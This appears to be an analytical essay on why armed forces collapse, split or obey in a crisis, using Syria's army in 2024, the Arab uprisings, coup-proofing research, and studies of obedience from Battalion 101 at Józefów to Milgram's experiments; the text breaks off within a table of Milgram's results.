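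### Beaten, abandoned or told to stop?

Syrian soldiers describe at least three kinds of defeat, one of which is being beaten in combat. In SyriaUntold's *Like the Day of Judgment* (2025), an officer called Daoud recalls being on a hill north-west of Aleppo on the first morning of the offensive. His men had been on alert for ten days and expected an attack. Rebels hit them with suicide drones, then with machine guns mounted on motorcycles and pickup trucks. Daoud fired back until an explosion knocked him unconscious, and he woke among the bodies of his men.

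Ahmed, a cadet at a military college in Homs, was guarding the wall when the students discovered, at about three in the morning, that all the senior officers had fled. Junior officers began passing on the names of others who had gone. Ahmed left with a group of cadets an hour later.

Near Damascus, a brigadier general who uses the name Hussein phoned his superiors for orders and reached nobody, so he told his conscripts to hand in their identity cards and go home. Most members of the air defence battalion were obeying their commander when they left that night, though an observer would have seen the whole battalion desert.

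Other soldiers say they were ordered to leave. In ABC News' *Syrian soldiers distance themselves from Assad in return for promised amnesty*, one man who had served in Aleppo said that his unit received orders "to leave everything and withdraw". A colonel quoted in EMEA Tribune's *The implosion of Assad’s army*, however, said that troops at Hama resisted at first, but that their resistance faded as orders stopped coming over the radio.

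Captured papers show why soldiers could have such different memories. Daraj's *"Strategic Redeployment" or Retreat?* (2025) reports that on 28 November the chief of staff put all units on full combat readiness, cancelled leave and told commanders to stay at their posts. By 5 and 6 December, other orders were moving battalions from one fallback position to another and calling it "redeployment". Rumours also spread that rebels had broken into the army's radio network and broadcast false orders to withdraw, which gave soldiers an excuse to leave whether or not they were true.

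Assad's foreign allies describe treachery in his army. In Middle East Eye's *How Syrian mutinies and betrayal sunk Iran's support for Assad*, a Syrian paramilitary commander says that on the second day of the offensive, a Syrian officer shot dead Iran's top military adviser during an argument about loyalty. Dozens of officers and their men then refused to fight. Two Iraqi commanders confirmed the shooting, but Iran's Revolutionary Guard announced that militants had killed the adviser in an attack. The commanders spoke anonymously, and because they were on the losing side, they had a reason to blame the defeat on betrayal.

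Accounts of Homs differ in the same way. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update, December 7, 2024*, the Syrian army decided it couldn't defend the city, and its commanders left by helicopter while their troops went overland towards the coast. The commanders who spoke to Middle East Eye said that Syrian soldiers shot at the Hezbollah fighters in front of them, killing eight, and that Iran's commander then ordered all his forces out of Syria. Both accounts could be true, and Ahmed's missing officers are consistent with either.

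### Did Syrian soldiers follow one another?

Khouli's own escape looks like contagion. On the first day, his officer phoned to say that a rebel convoy was coming and that the men must stand and fight. Khouli cut his phone's signal, took off his uniform and left without his rifle. When he looked back, he told Reuters, everyone was walking behind him. He thought seeing one person flee had made the rest follow. But they all faced the same convoy for the same pay, so some might have left without him.

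Soldiers also had less to fear from surrendering than in earlier years. The New Arab suggests that the rebels' generally humane treatment of prisoners encouraged more defections. That treatment could have acted as a common cause, if soldiers believed a general promise of safety, or through contagion, if they waited to see what happened to the first men who surrendered.

Rebel strength alone does not easily explain the Syrian army's final days. Syria Revisited's *Those Who Fought and Those Who Fled* reports that the army began leaving its positions in the east on 5 December, the day Hama fell. The next day, more than 500 soldiers and officers in southern units defected. Local opponents had risen up in the south, but the rebels advancing from Aleppo were far from most of these troops.

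News that Hama had fallen probably reached all the garrisons within hours. It was a common shock, because every unit learned that the road to Homs was open. Soldiers also learned that others had failed, so the news could spread failure by contagion too. We can't separate the two effects without a record of what each garrison heard and when.

The army may have ordered troops out of some posts that appeared deserted. On 5 December, according to one of the telegrams that Daraj found, the special forces commander in the desert was to gather three battalions at an airbase and then move to Homs. The army may have given up part of the east to try to save the road to Damascus.

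The tendency of soldiers to follow one another also doesn't easily explain why the generals stopped organizing a defense. According to Sayigh's *Anatomy of a Military Fall* (2024), the senior command at first tried to form new defensive lines and then became completely passive, although Assad still had loyal units that could have defended Damascus for a while. Sayigh suggests that the generals may have given up on Assad when they concluded that he could no longer get foreign help. If so, a few people at the top turned a retreat into the collapse of the army, and many units never had to decide whether to refuse to fight.

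### Syrian units that held longer

Syria Revisited traced units through death notices and videos posted by government supporters. One regiment of the 25th Division, an elite formation with Russian backing, joined the fighting west of Aleppo on the first afternoon. At Saraqib, a town on the main highway, troops repelled several assaults over about 24 hours before most of the troops withdrew on orders. Around Hama, local militias and elite troops held parts of the line for several days.

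The same sources confirm more than 180 dead on the Aleppo front by 30 November and more than 130 at Hama by 5 December. These are minimum figures, and some of the dead may have been trying to escape. But the dead include generals, colonels and battalion commanders, so not every officer fled.

Other units barely took part. The 1st Division had a large force near Aleppo that seems to have stayed in place until the general withdrawal. The command reinforced the north with militias and elite units but apparently sent no regular army units from elsewhere. Syria Revisited suggests that the defence ministry may have distrusted its conscripts, many of them Sunni Muslims like most of the rebels, and kept them near Damascus. If so, the government expected those units to fail together and never found out whether they would have fought.

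Reuters could not establish how large the army was by 2024. The last published estimate was 130,000 in 2020, and the confirmed dead on the two main fronts equal about one in 420 of that number. Almost the whole army stopped serving Assad within 12 days, but the pace varied widely. According to an army complaints page, three regiments west of Aleppo fell in less than an hour. Government troops abandoned the Idlib front in under a day, Hama held until the ninth day, and many garrisons in the south and around Damascus lasted until the final weekend.

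### Mosul, June 2014

Iraq's army suffered a similar collapse in Mosul, the country's second-largest city, in June 2014, but without the sudden loss of an ally. American troops had left Iraq two and a half years earlier, in December 2011. Islamic State fighters, probably fewer than two thousand, attacked Mosul on 6 June, and the city fell on 10 June. The garrison had tens of thousands of soldiers and police on paper, though far fewer were actually there.

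Here too, missing soldiers and corrupt officers were old problems. Later that year, Prime Minister Haider al-Abadi announced that investigators had found 50,000 ghost soldiers in four divisions. The sudden change came on the night of 9 June, when the most senior generals left the western half of the city. As word of their departure spread, the remaining troops fled. The loss of their commanders was the common cause, but many soldiers learned of it by watching others leave.

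The Iraqi collapse stopped short of Baghdad. About four of the army's fourteen divisions collapsed. On 13 June, Iraq's leading cleric issued a call to arms, which tens of thousands of Shia volunteers answered, and Iran sent advisers. Many of the volunteers joined militias with their own commanders and their own reasons to fight, so the loss of the generals in Mosul gave them little reason to run.

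## During uprisings, do armies defect whole or in pieces?

Iraq's army broke only in part, and armies facing a popular uprising can do the same. The Arab uprisings of 2011 offer an unusually good comparison. Between December 2010 and March 2011, crowds in six countries began to demand change, and soon the end of the regime. All six rulers turned to their armies, with very different results. The figures below come from Lutterbeck (2011), *Arab Uprisings and Armed Forces*, and the deaths are estimates made by late 2011.

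| Country | Size of armed forces | What the armed forces did | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tunisia | 35,000 | Stayed together and did not crush the protests | 300 |
| Egypt | 468,500 | Stayed together while the high command pushed the president out | 850 |
| Libya | 76,000 | Split, with many eastern units joining the rebels and elite brigades fighting for the ruler | 30,000 |
| Yemen | 66,700, perhaps a third of them fictitious | Split, with one general's division and other units joining the opposition | 225 |
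| Bahrain | 8,200 | Stayed together and put down the protests | 36 |
| Syria | 292,600 | Kept its structure and fought for the ruler, but lost soldiers one by one | 3,000 |

Egyptian soldiers were divided over the 2011 protests, but the army as a whole broke with President Hosni Mubarak only when its generals did. Some officers joined the crowd on Tahrir Square in Cairo, while army units there stood by as armed Mubarak supporters charged the protesters on camels and horses. On 10 February, the Supreme Council of the Armed Forces announced that it was in open-ended session, in a communiqué that did not mention the president. Mubarak handed the council power the next day.

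In Libya, units in the eastern city of Benghazi drove out forces loyal to Muammar Qaddafi within days, while the Khamis Brigade, about 10,000 men under one of Qaddafi's sons, fought for him until the regime fell. *Coup-proofing and Desertion*, a student thesis at Leiden University, gives second-hand figures of 8,000 defectors in the first month and only 10,000 to 20,000 soldiers remaining by June, out of more than 50,000. If those are roughly right, well over half the army had gone by June, and many of the missing had probably gone home rather than fight for either side.

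Yemen's army split along lines of command. In March 2011, after soldiers shot dead 46 protesters in the capital, General Ali Mohsen al-Ahmar announced that he was joining the revolution and sent tanks of his First Armoured Division to protect the crowds. Within minutes, the Republican Guard, commanded by the president's son, had tanks at the palace, the defence ministry and the central bank.

In late 2011, Lutterbeck wrote that Syria's army had cracked down without significant defections. Soldiers deserted en masse as the war went on, but they were mostly conscripts and junior officers, and the high command stayed with President Bashar al-Assad. The estimate of 130,000 soldiers in 2020 is less than half the 2011 figure. However, the two figures may not cover the same services, and deaths and draft evasion explain part of the drop.

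The Egyptian and Bahraini armies behaved like the all-or-none army in the earlier table of failure distributions, with opposite results for their rulers. Soldiers in Libya and Yemen moved together in brigades and divisions, while those in Syria mostly moved individually or in small groups. Each army's response to one uprising is only one draw from its failure distribution, though, and Egypt's army might have split if the generals had ordered it to shoot.

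### Did the Egyptian and Tunisian armies defect at all?

Journalists and scholars often describe the Egyptian and Tunisian armies as having defected to the people. Amy Austin Holmes and Kevin Koehler, writing for Good Authority, call this a myth. They argue that the Egyptian generals removed Mubarak to save the regime, and went on protecting him and his family. Mubarak felt safe enough to stay in Egypt and move to one of his villas. They say the Tunisian army largely followed orders throughout, including orders to use limited violence. The insubordination in Tunisia was a police mutiny, since it came from forces under the Interior Ministry.

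Neither army clearly went over to the president's opponents. Egypt's generals failed in Mubarak's eyes, but not in the eyes of the military establishment he had come from. The distinction also matters to the public, because an army that removes a president to protect its own position may later shoot the people who cheered it. The Egyptian army killed two protesters in Tahrir Square within two months of Mubarak's removal, and in 2013 it overthrew the elected president, Mohamed Morsi.

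For Tunisia, the objection shifts the focus from the army, which had only 35,000 soldiers, to the police, who numbered 130,000 to 150,000. If some police mutinied while the army obeyed, Tunisia is evidence that two organisations serving one ruler can behave differently, and is no longer an example of an army refusing as a body.

Scholars still disagree about the Tunisian army's role. Lutterbeck, relying largely on press reports from 2011, says that its chief, Rachid Ammar, forbade his men to fire on demonstrators and told President Ben Ali he was finished. Wolf's later reconstruction supports Holmes and Koehler on the army's loyalty. Others still hold that the army did much to end the regime. They all agree that the army did not break up, which matters most for correlation.

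### Generals as politicians, soldiers as employees

Albrecht and Ohl (2016) argue in *Exit, Resistance, Loyalty* that most explanations of why some armies held together while others split ignore rank. A soldier ordered to suppress an uprising can stay loyal and use force, resist by joining the challenger or staging a coup, or exit by staying in barracks or leaving the country. Senior officers and their subordinates choose among these options for different reasons.

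*Why some (but not all) Middle East militaries stand by their leaders*, a summary by Albrecht in the Washington Post, presents the argument in two steps. The ruler first orders the top commanders to put down the revolt. They belong to the political elite, and because nobody knows early in an uprising who will win, they usually prefer to keep the rewards they have rather than risk them for larger ones. The commanders then give orders to their subordinates, who do the shooting and get shot at. For these soldiers, service is mainly a job, often with poor prospects. They may well want to leave, but they obey as long as their commanders can watch, pay and punish them.

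This is a principal-agent model, which economists use for situations where one person relies on another whose interests differ. Albrecht and Ohl based it on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and witnesses from Bahrain, Yemen and Syria. Silverman, in a working paper on Tunisia, Egypt, Libya and Syria, proposes a similar sequence in which the military leadership decides whether to retain, replace or remove the regime, and the rank and file then accept that decision or defect.

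The model explains how soldiers' behaviour can be correlated even if their opinions are not. Mohsen had grown marginal in Yemen's regime and expected the president's son to inherit power, which made resistance more attractive as the protests continued. When he changed sides, his division did too, because he paid the men's salaries directly and controlled their pay whichever side he was on. His decision was a common cause for the whole division, but not for the soldiers whom the president's son commanded.

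In Syria, by contrast, the top commanders never changed sides, so whole units had no signal to follow. At first, overlapping intelligence services caught and punished soldiers who tried to leave. As the war weakened that control, soldiers left individually when they got the chance. Albrecht thinks this is why Syria's army survived as an organisation while Yemen's virtually dissolved.

### Rulers who prepare for the wrong threat

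Other scholars put more weight on how the ruler had organised the armed forces before the uprising. Bou Nassif's *Endgames* starts from coup-proofing, the measures a ruler takes to prevent the military from seizing power. Dictators have good reason to prioritise this. *Mass Protests and the Military* (Croissant, Kuehn and Eschenauer, 2018) reports that coups by soldiers or other insiders removed a third of the autocratic leaders who fell between 1950 and 2012, while nonviolent mass protest removed only 7%.

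Bou Nassif argues that different methods of coup-proofing have different side effects:

- Favouring the ruler's own ethnic or religious group gives officers of every rank in that group a reason to defend the ruler.
- Enriching only the generals can set junior officers against them.
- Counterbalancing tends to unite army officers, because they share a dislike of the police or whichever other organisation the ruler has built up against them.
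- Playing officers off against one another spreads mistrust inside the army.

An army that resents a favoured police force is unlikely to rescue the ruler once the police have lost control of the streets. Bou Nassif therefore thinks counterbalancing works against coups but encourages the military to abandon the ruler in an uprising. Sheena Greitens, who studied secret police in East Asia, had argued that no ruler can build a force that is ideal against both elites and crowds. Bou Nassif partly disagrees, because officers who share an aversion to the ruler's opponents may be useful against both.

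Lutterbeck offers a simpler version based on how far an army runs on merit and rules rather than personal ties, and how closely it is linked to society, for example through conscription. In this scheme, rule-bound armies with strong links to society tolerate protests, armies built on personal ties resist them, and armies with hardly any common institutions fracture. The scheme fits all six countries, but Lutterbeck classified the armies after seeing what they did. If Syria's army had split in the first month, it would have been easy to describe it as "highly fragmented".

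The two kinds of explanation are hard to separate in the countries where they seem strongest. Lutterbeck reports that Alawites, the Assads' religious minority, were about 12% of Syria's population but 70% of its career soldiers and an estimated 80–90% of its officers. Most conscripts were Sunni. If mostly Sunni conscripts leave and mostly Alawite officers stay, both rank and religion predict who leaves. A fair test would compare Sunni officers with Alawite conscripts in the same units. Bahrain has the same problem because it bars its Shia majority from the armed forces and also has a force small enough, at 8,200, for commanders from the ruling family to watch closely.

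Yemen provides more useful evidence. The president had given the main commands to members of his own tribe, including Mohsen, who by some accounts was his half-brother. Mohsen defected despite these ties, apparently because he expected to lose out to a closer relative. His men's dependence on him then mattered more than his ties to the president. The case involves only one general in one country, but it favours Albrecht and Ohl, at least on who follows whom.

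### Forty uprisings

Croissant and colleagues looked beyond 2011, collecting cases of what they call the dictator's endgame, in which peaceful crowds demand that the ruler step down, the police fail to stop them, and the ruler's survival depends on the military.

The researchers began with an existing catalogue of resistance campaigns and kept those that were mainly nonviolent, had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to change the regime or its leader. They extended the list from 2006 to 2014, limited it to dictatorships and dropped campaigns that had met little repression. They then studied each remaining case to check whether the protests had threatened the ruler and the police had failed. Of 79 campaigns, 40 qualified, from Poland in 1956 to Burkina Faso in 2014.

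In 19 of the 40 cases, the military used large-scale violence against the protesters. In 15, it shifted its loyalty, which includes staying in barracks. In the other six, it staged a coup. Military governments were the most likely to get the repression they wanted, and did so in nine of twelve cases.

The list covers armies facing crowds that the police could not handle, which is the hardest case for the ruler, so these proportions can't be used to estimate how often soldiers in general obey. It leaves out every uprising that the police suppressed, and it may also leave out cases where rulers foresaw that the army would refuse and gave in before asking.

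The list also cannot show how often armies split, because Croissant and colleagues coded the decision of the military as an institution and gave each army one label per uprising. Libya and Yemen are coded as repression, like Bahrain, although factions within each of those two armies were soon fighting each other. Venezuela in 1958 is also coded as repression, although its military was deeply divided and disgruntled soldiers mutinied after the crackdown. Estimating a failure distribution would require a count of the battalions or soldiers on each side, and nobody has published one for all forty cases.

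The label also records only the army's first decision. Iran's army fired on crowds in 1978 but declared itself neutral in February 1979, and the monarchy's last government fell. In Mali in 1991, soldiers shot protesters, and officers arrested the president a few days later. Both cases count as repression. *Durable, Fickle, or Irrelevant?* (Katz, 2026) quotes the historian Crane Brinton's old claim that no government has fallen to attackers before losing control of its armed forces or the ability to use them effectively. Twelve of the nineteen rulers whose armies repressed protests still lost office within a year. That figure doesn't refute Brinton, because some of these rulers, including those of Iran and Mali, lost control of their armies first. It does show that an army can massacre protesters for a ruler and then fail to protect him a few weeks later.

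### What kept armies on the ruler's side?

Croissant and colleagues also recorded whether each ruler practised counterbalancing, and whether promotion in the army depended on family, tribe, religion or region. They report that armies repressed protests in 12 of the 28 cases with counterbalancing and in 11 of the 17 with this kind of favouritism. Their appendix gives the coding for each case, so the two factors can be combined.

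| How the ruler had organised the forces | Cases | Repression | Loyalty shift | Coup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterbalancing only | 17 | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Counterbalancing and favouritism | 11 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Favouritism only | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 6 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

When rulers built up a rival to the army without filling the army with their own people, only four armies out of seventeen defended them. When rulers did both, eight out of eleven armies defended them. This fits Bou Nassif's argument that a slighted army will not defend a ruler against protesters. If the two groups did not differ, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

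That calculation treats the cases as independent, but they came in waves. Four of the seventeen are communist governments in eastern Europe that fell in 1989 and the early 1990s, after Moscow had stopped supporting them. Six of the twenty-eight in the top two rows are the Arab countries of 2011. Without those two waves, the figures are four out of eleven and four out of seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

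The coding is also broader than the theory. A case counts as counterbalancing if the regime had at least one civilian security agency that watched and balanced the military, so the category includes countries with one united army and a strong secret police.

Neither counterbalancing nor favouritism predicts which armies will split, since Bahrain, Libya, Syria and Yemen all had both. In Libya and Yemen, where the armies split, people outside the ruler's inner circle commanded whole formations with their own weapons and bases. Bahrain kept the distrusted group out of the armed forces, while Syria scattered members of its distrusted group among units with loyal officers. Most Syrian air force pilots were Sunni, but they relied on ground crews and an intelligence service that were mainly Alawite. A disaffected Syrian soldier could leave but had little chance of taking a brigade with him. This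 explanation fits all four countries, but it is easy to find an explanation that fits four cases after the event.

### Safer from coups, closer to civil war

Counterbalancing makes armed organisations less likely to all make the same choice between defecting and staying loyal, but it can make members of each organisation more likely to choose alike, because they resent the same rival. Ethnic favouritism also pushes members of the favoured organisation towards the same choice by giving them all the same stake in the ruler's survival.

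Suppose a ruler has an army of 100 battalions that always acts as one and has a 10% chance of turning on the ruler in any coup attempt. The ruler then divides it into a regular army and a guard of 50 battalions each, with separate commanders, pay and barracks. Each force still acts as one and has a 10% chance of turning, but independently of the other. Both turn in 1% of attempts, and exactly one turns in 18%.

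Suppose an uprising breaks out against a ruler who has filled the guard with members of a favoured minority and left the regular army to conscripts. The conscripts have relatives in the crowd, so the regular army has a 50% chance of turning, while the guard has a 5% chance. The average chance for a battalion is therefore 27.5%, and the table compares this divided force with a single army that has the same average.

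| Crisis | Force | All stay loyal | Half turn | All turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coup attempt | One army | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Coup attempt | Army and guard | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Uprising | One army | 72.5% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Uprising | Army and favoured guard | 47.5% | 50% | 2.5% |

As in the earlier example with ten organisations, dividing the force replaces total losses with more frequent partial ones, and here a partial loss means half the force faces the other half. In a coup, a split usually helps the ruler. Plotters need to win within hours. As Singh's work on Ghana suggests, officers who expect the guard to fight have good reason not to join, so some coups will never start.

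When an army splits during an uprising, the part that defects has the protesters' support and may be able to hold a city, as the rebels held Benghazi. The part the regime favoured fears what a new government would do to it, so it has little reason to surrender. Neither side can count on a quick win, and civil war becomes likely.

For the public, the divided force is even more dangerous, because one obedient organisation can carry out a massacre. The single army stays loyal in 72.5% of these uprisings, while at least half of the divided force stays loyal in 97.5%.

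The percentages are invented, and the two organisations may not be independent. If the guard follows the army, splits will be rarer than in the table. But a rival guard may become more loyal because the army has turned. If the guard never turned when the army did, the chance of a split in an uprising would rise to 55%.

This protection worked during a mutiny in Niger in August 2026. Associated Press' *Inside 24-hour mutiny* (2026) reports that soldiers took comrades hostage at an air base in the capital and fought loyalist forces near the presidential palace. The presidential guard and other loyal units, with help from Russian troops, defeated them in about a day. According to a European diplomat, the mutineers had been trying to rally soldiers stationed outside the city. In 2023, however, the same guard overthrew the elected president it was supposed to defend. Its commander then was Abdourahamane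 Tchiani, who now rules Niger.

### Bangladesh, Nepal, Madagascar and Iran

In each of four large uprisings since 2024, some part of the security forces killed protesters, but what the other parts did varied.

In Bangladesh, student protests over government job quotas grew in July 2024 into a movement against Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina. Police, paramilitary forces and ruling-party supporters shot at the crowds for weeks, and the UN human rights office later estimated that as many as 1,400 people had died. The army had been enforcing a curfew since 20 July. On the night of 4 August, its generals decided that soldiers would not fire on civilians to enforce it, and Hasina flew to India the next day.

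The army thus acted together, with no sign that any formation fought for Hasina. The police had also mostly acted together, but in support of her. After she left, crowds attacked police stations across the country and officers abandoned them in large numbers. The police, who had already failed by the public's standard in July, therefore provided no protection in August.

Nepal's army stayed united throughout the crisis of September 2025. On 8 September, police shot dead 19 people protesting against corruption and a ban on social media. The next day, crowds burned the parliament and many other government buildings, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. The army evacuated ministers but did not try to put down the crowds by force. That night it took over security in the capital, and its chief then helped negotiate an interim government. Nepal would not qualify for a list of dictators'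 endgames because it was a democracy, and it is unclear whether anyone ordered the army to shoot.

At first, only part of Madagascar's security forces defected. Protests over water and power cuts began on 25 September 2025, and the gendarmerie, a military police force, helped suppress them. On 11 October, soldiers of CAPSAT, an army unit responsible for personnel and administration, refused to help suppress the protests, called on others to do the same and joined the crowd in the capital. The same unit had helped bring President Andry Rajoelina to power in 2009.

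CAPSAT claimed command of all the armed forces the next day and installed a new army chief. Gendarmes who had policed the protests also broke with the government. Rajoelina left the country, and on 14 October a CAPSAT colonel, Michael Randrianirina, took power. Within three days of one unit's refusal, the president had no force willing to fight for him. The speed and order of events suggest contagion, though shared grievances over the power cuts and the shootings probably made the other units more willing to follow.

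Iran's security forces held together when protests over the collapse of the currency began in Tehran at the end of December 2025 and spread across the country. The crackdown was worst on 8 and 9 January 2026. The government itself put the dead at more than 3,000, and activists' counts were much higher. Iran has practised counterbalancing since 1979, with a regular army, the Revolutionary Guards, the Guards' volunteer militia and the police, so if one organisation had refused, others could still have carried out the killing. No formation publicly changed sides in the crackdown. Individual soldiers or police may have refused, but the authorities had shut down the internet, and a conscript who quietly stayed at home would have left little trace.

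## Why do ordinary units so often obey orders to kill civilians?

Iran's security forces failed the public in January 2026 because enough of their members obeyed their commanders, though by the government's standard they succeeded. Historians know far more about an older failure of the same kind, in occupied Poland in July 1942. That case is unusual because the commander began by offering to excuse his men from taking part.

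Reserve Police Battalion 101 had about 500 men, most of them from Hamburg, who had not been selected for their willingness to kill. *One Day in Jozefow* (Browning, 1991) reconstructs what they did from the interrogations of 210 former members in the 1960s and early 1970s. The men's average age was 39, and the army considered them too old for the front. Many had been dockers, lorry drivers or clerks. About a quarter belonged to the Nazi Party, but all of them had grown up before it came to power.

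### The offer at Józefów

At daybreak on 13 July, Major Wilhelm Trapp gathered the battalion at the village of Józefów. With tears in his eyes, he told the men that they had orders to round up about 1,800 Jews, send the young men to a labour camp and shoot everyone else. He then said that any of the older men in the battalion who did not feel up to this could step out.

After a pause, one man stepped forward. His captain started to berate him, but Trapp told the captain to be quiet. Ten or twelve others then stepped forward. Together they made up about one in forty of the battalion.

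More men got out of the shooting later that day. Before it began, several asked their company's first sergeant for other work, and he put them on guard duty. Others asked the captain, who refused. Once it started, some men shot one or two people and could not continue, and a few loitered around the trucks trying to look busy. Officers excused men who had begun to miss on purpose. But when a sergeant in another company repeated Trapp's offer, nobody accepted it. Most men in the firing squads kept shooting until dusk. By then the battalion had killed about 1,500 people.

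Browning later estimated that 10–20% of the battalion's policemen refused to shoot or evaded it. Suppose each of the 500 men had a 20% chance of refusing, independently of the rest. The number of refusals would nearly always fall between 75 and 125, leaving Trapp with at least 375 men, and one of his companies did its shooting with about seventy men. Independent refusals on this scale change which policemen do the killing without protecting the victims. To stop the massacre, either most of the battalion had to refuse together or Trapp had to refuse on their behalf.

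### Browning and Goldhagen

Many of the policemen later said that they had had no choice. Browning rejects this because, although the battalion was under orders to kill, each man could withdraw. Among those who admitted they had a choice, one explained that he had not wanted his comrades to think him a coward. Two who had stayed out of the shooting said that they had businesses at home, so promotion in the police did not matter to them.

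Browning uses such testimony to explain the killing in terms of conformity, careerism and unthinking acceptance of the politics of the time. *Ordinary Men*, the book that followed, put less weight on deference to authority or fear of punishment. But authority clearly mattered to Trapp, who complained bitterly about the order all day and still insisted on carrying it out.

Habit then made the killing easier. Men who had shot all day at Józefów found later operations less disturbing, and most of these did not require them to shoot at close range. They surrounded ghettos while auxiliaries, recruited from prisoner-of-war camps, drove the inhabitants onto trains to the Treblinka death camp. Decades later the policemen spoke of these deportations with little sense of responsibility, since they had only been in the cordon.

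The political scientist Daniel Goldhagen read many of the same interrogations but concluded that the policemen killed because they thought it was right. In *The “Willing Executioners”/“Ordinary Men” Debate* (Goldhagen, Browning and Wieseltier, 1996), he argued that most Germans already believed Jews were so dangerous that Germany had to get rid of them. Browning agreed that large numbers of ordinary Germans took part, often willingly, but he did not think one belief could explain it.

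Goldhagen's best evidence concerns people who did more than their orders required. One member of Battalion 101 recalled that so many men volunteered for firing squads that officers had to turn some away. Men also ordered copies of photographs of the killings as souvenirs. In the last weeks of the war, guards marched prisoners away from a camp at Helmbrechts in Germany. On the second day, an adjutant to SS leader Heinrich Himmler told the guards to stop killing Jews and to treat the prisoners well. The guards nevertheless killed 275 of the 580 Jewish women during the three-week march, but none of the roughly 600 non-Jewish women who had set out with them. Conformity could have spread cruelty among the guards, but neither conformity nor obedience explains why they killed only Jewish women.

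Browning replied with cases in which shared antisemitism seems either too weak an explanation or irrelevant:

- Oswald Rufeisen, a Jew passing as a Pole, worked for eight months as an interpreter at a German police post in Mir, in what is now Belarus. He reported that three of the thirteen policemen always stayed away from operations against Jews, and that nobody bothered them about it. Others took part but seemed to him to regard the killing as dirty.
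- In January 1943, a group of reserve policemen were about to go to the cinema when they heard that Poles had shot a German policeman. They went to the village of Niezdów, killed twelve to fifteen elderly Poles, burned the houses and returned to the cinema.
- Fourteen young men from Luxembourg served in Battalion 101. They had not grown up in German political culture, yet a German witness placed the Luxembourgers in his company at every operation.

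Rufeisen's testimony is valuable because he had no crime of his own to excuse. The evidence about the Luxembourgers is much weaker. It comes from one witness and from the memoirs of two of the Luxembourgers, which do not mention Jews at all. Browning infers that the two men would have written about refusing to kill Jews if they had refused.

We can infer little from the policemen's silence about antisemitism. Beorn (2011), in *A Calculus of Complicity*, points out that the legal definitions of the time gave German suspects good reason to avoid any hint of a racist motive. Browning himself thinks the silence leaves the question open.

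Both explanations predict that most men in a unit will act alike. The belief Goldhagen describes is a common cause that was already present in each man, while the conformity Browning describes depends on what the men saw one another do. If each man had been asked alone and in private, Browning's explanation predicts that more would have refused than in public, while Goldhagen's predicts about the same number. Nobody ran that test, but several men at Józefów who had not stepped out in front of the battalion asked a sergeant to excuse them before the shooting started. This favours Browning a little, although by then a doctor had shown them where to aim, so they also knew better what they would have to do.

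### Three companies with the same order

At Józefów one commander passed on one order, whereas in Belarus nine months earlier, three commanders in a single battalion had all received the same order and each responded differently.

On about 7 October 1941, Major Alfred Commichau of the German army's 691st Infantry Regiment ordered his company commanders to kill all the Jews in their areas. The battalion was guarding territory about 150 kilometres behind the front, and partisans had caused few casualties in the region. Frey, Beorn and colleagues (2014), in *Ordinary Soldiers*, describe what happened next:

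- First Lieutenant Hermann Kuhls, an SS member whose soldiers knew him as an outspoken antisemite, had his company begin shooting immediately.
- First Lieutenant Josef Sibille refused. Commichau kept telephoning, and finally asked when Sibille would "be hard for once". Sibille answered that in this case he never would.
- Captain Friedrich Nöll, whose company was in the village of Krucha, ignored the order until it arrived in writing. He then asked for volunteers, and none came forward. So he told his first sergeant, Emil Zimber, to see to it, and withdrew to his office.

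Zimber read the order to a platoon that had just returned from a night operation. The soldiers were indignant, but Zimber said that nothing could be done. With help from local police, they shot 114 people by Frey and colleagues' count, or at least 150 according to Beorn's earlier article.

Party loyalty would not have predicted who refused. Sibille was a Nazi Party member too, and the US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Case Study* lists him as the local leader of a Nazi teachers' group. Nöll, also a teacher, had spent four years in the SA, the party's paramilitary wing. Sibille's family thought he had refused partly for religious reasons.

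The differences between the three officers therefore mattered a great deal, but there was much less variety among the soldiers under them. Two companies killed and one did not, and each did what its commander had decided. Sibille's soldiers may have been no more humane than Nöll's, but because Sibille refused, they did not have to choose whether to kill.

A few of Nöll's men acted differently from the rest. One sergeant asked Zimber beforehand to leave him out, and Zimber agreed. Private Wilhelm Magel and a sergeant with a doctorate in theology asked to leave the firing squad, and Zimber said they could go once replacements arrived. When Zimber gave the order to fire, Magel shut his eyes and did not aim. The theologian apparently missed on purpose too, because the person in front of them was still standing. Their reluctance saved nobody. Zimber told a local policeman to shoot instead, and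 the two men still helped with the massacre by going back to guard the people waiting in the square.

The order itself was the common cause. Browning's *Ordinary Men*, extracted in The Montreal Review, distinguishes massacres by enraged soldiers from "atrocity by policy", which people carry out with calculation. An ambush that enrages one company gives a company in the next valley no reason to kill anyone, but a policy can reach both on the same day. Commichau's order came two weeks after a conference in Mogilev where army and SS officers had linked Jews to the partisans. His adjutant attended, along with many other officers from across the region.

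The way an officer put the choice to his men may have mattered too. Nöll asked soldiers to step forward if they were willing to shoot, and nobody did. Trapp asked men to step forward if they were unwilling, and about a dozen did. Nearly everyone stayed put both times. These were different units under different officers, and the policeman who remembered a surplus of volunteers said that there had been one at Józefów as well. Still, a general who counted only the men who stepped forward would have concluded that Nöll's company solidly opposed the killing and Trapp's battalion solidly supported it, although both units carried it out.

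### What happened when two people refused in Milgram's laboratory

Historians can't test how the other men at Józefów would have acted if more had stepped out at the start, but the psychologist Stanley Milgram could vary what other people did in his experiments because he hired them. In the experiment first reported in *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963), an experimenter told members of the public to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers, up to 450 volts. The learner was an actor and received no shocks. Of 40 participants, 26 continued to 450 volts and 14 stopped earlier.

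Milgram then ran more than twenty variations in 1961 and 1962. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collects the results, checked against his handwritten data sheets. The table gives some of the results most relevant to armed units.

| Variation | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Baseline, with the learner crying out in the next room | 25 of 40 |
| Learner in the same room | 16 of 40 |
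| Two fellow participants (actors) refuse to go on | 4 of 40 |
| Two fellow participants (actors) press for obedience | 29 of 40 |
| An actor gives the shocks while the participant reads the questions | 37 of 40 |
| Experimenter leaves the room | 9 of 40 |
| Participant chooses the level of shock | 1 of 40 |

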